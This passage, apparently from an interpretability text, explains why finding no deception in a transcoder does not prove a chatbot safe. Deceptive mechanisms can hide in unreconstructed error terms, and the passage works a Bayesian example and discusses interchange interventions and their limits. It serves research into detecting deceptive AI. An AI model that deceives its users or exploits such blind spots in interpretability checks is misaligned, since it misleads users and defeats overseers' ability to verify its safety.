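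Suppose a safety team searches a transcoder for signs that a chatbot deceives its users and finds none. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the chatbot is safe. A substitute can reproduce a model's outputs by different means, so it may lack some of the original's mechanisms and contain others of its own. They call this the proxy fidelity problem.

Error terms make this problem easy to overlook. If a deceptive mechanism worked entirely through activity that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, the local replacement model would still match the original's output perfectly, but the mechanism would be in the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

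A clean result isn't worthless, but its value depends on how often the search would find a deceptive mechanism that was really there. Say the team initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has one. If the search would find it 60% of the time and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90} \approx 4.3\% .$$

If the search would find it just 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 9.1%. The team could estimate this rate by training test models with known deceptive habits and counting how many the search finds. But planted habits may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

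#### Checking the original

Barez and colleagues' main remedy is to test the substitute's mechanisms against the original with interchange interventions. Suppose a feature in the transcoder seems to represent the capital city in a question. Researchers run the original on a question about France and another about Denmark, then copy the activity that corresponds to this feature from the second run into the first. If the original now answers as though the question were about Denmark, the feature probably represents what they thought. Researchers can also use such tests during training to push a substitute towards the original's mechanisms.

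*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard. It grades claims about features on six levels, and the strongest claims require researchers to change the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Weaker tests can be misleading. For example, sparse autoencoders (relatives of transcoders) whose features had barely changed from their random starting values scored almost as well on several common measures as fully trained ones.

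Interventions on the original also have limits. They are often coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and used the layer at which the change had the greatest effect. Results from a few prompts may not hold for others, particularly unusual ones. Researchers also need a suspected mechanism to test, so interventions can confirm that a mechanism found in the substitute exists in the original, but they can't reveal mechanisms the substitute missed. To look for those, the team has to test the chatbot itself, including on the kinds of prompt that the substitute reconstructs badly.
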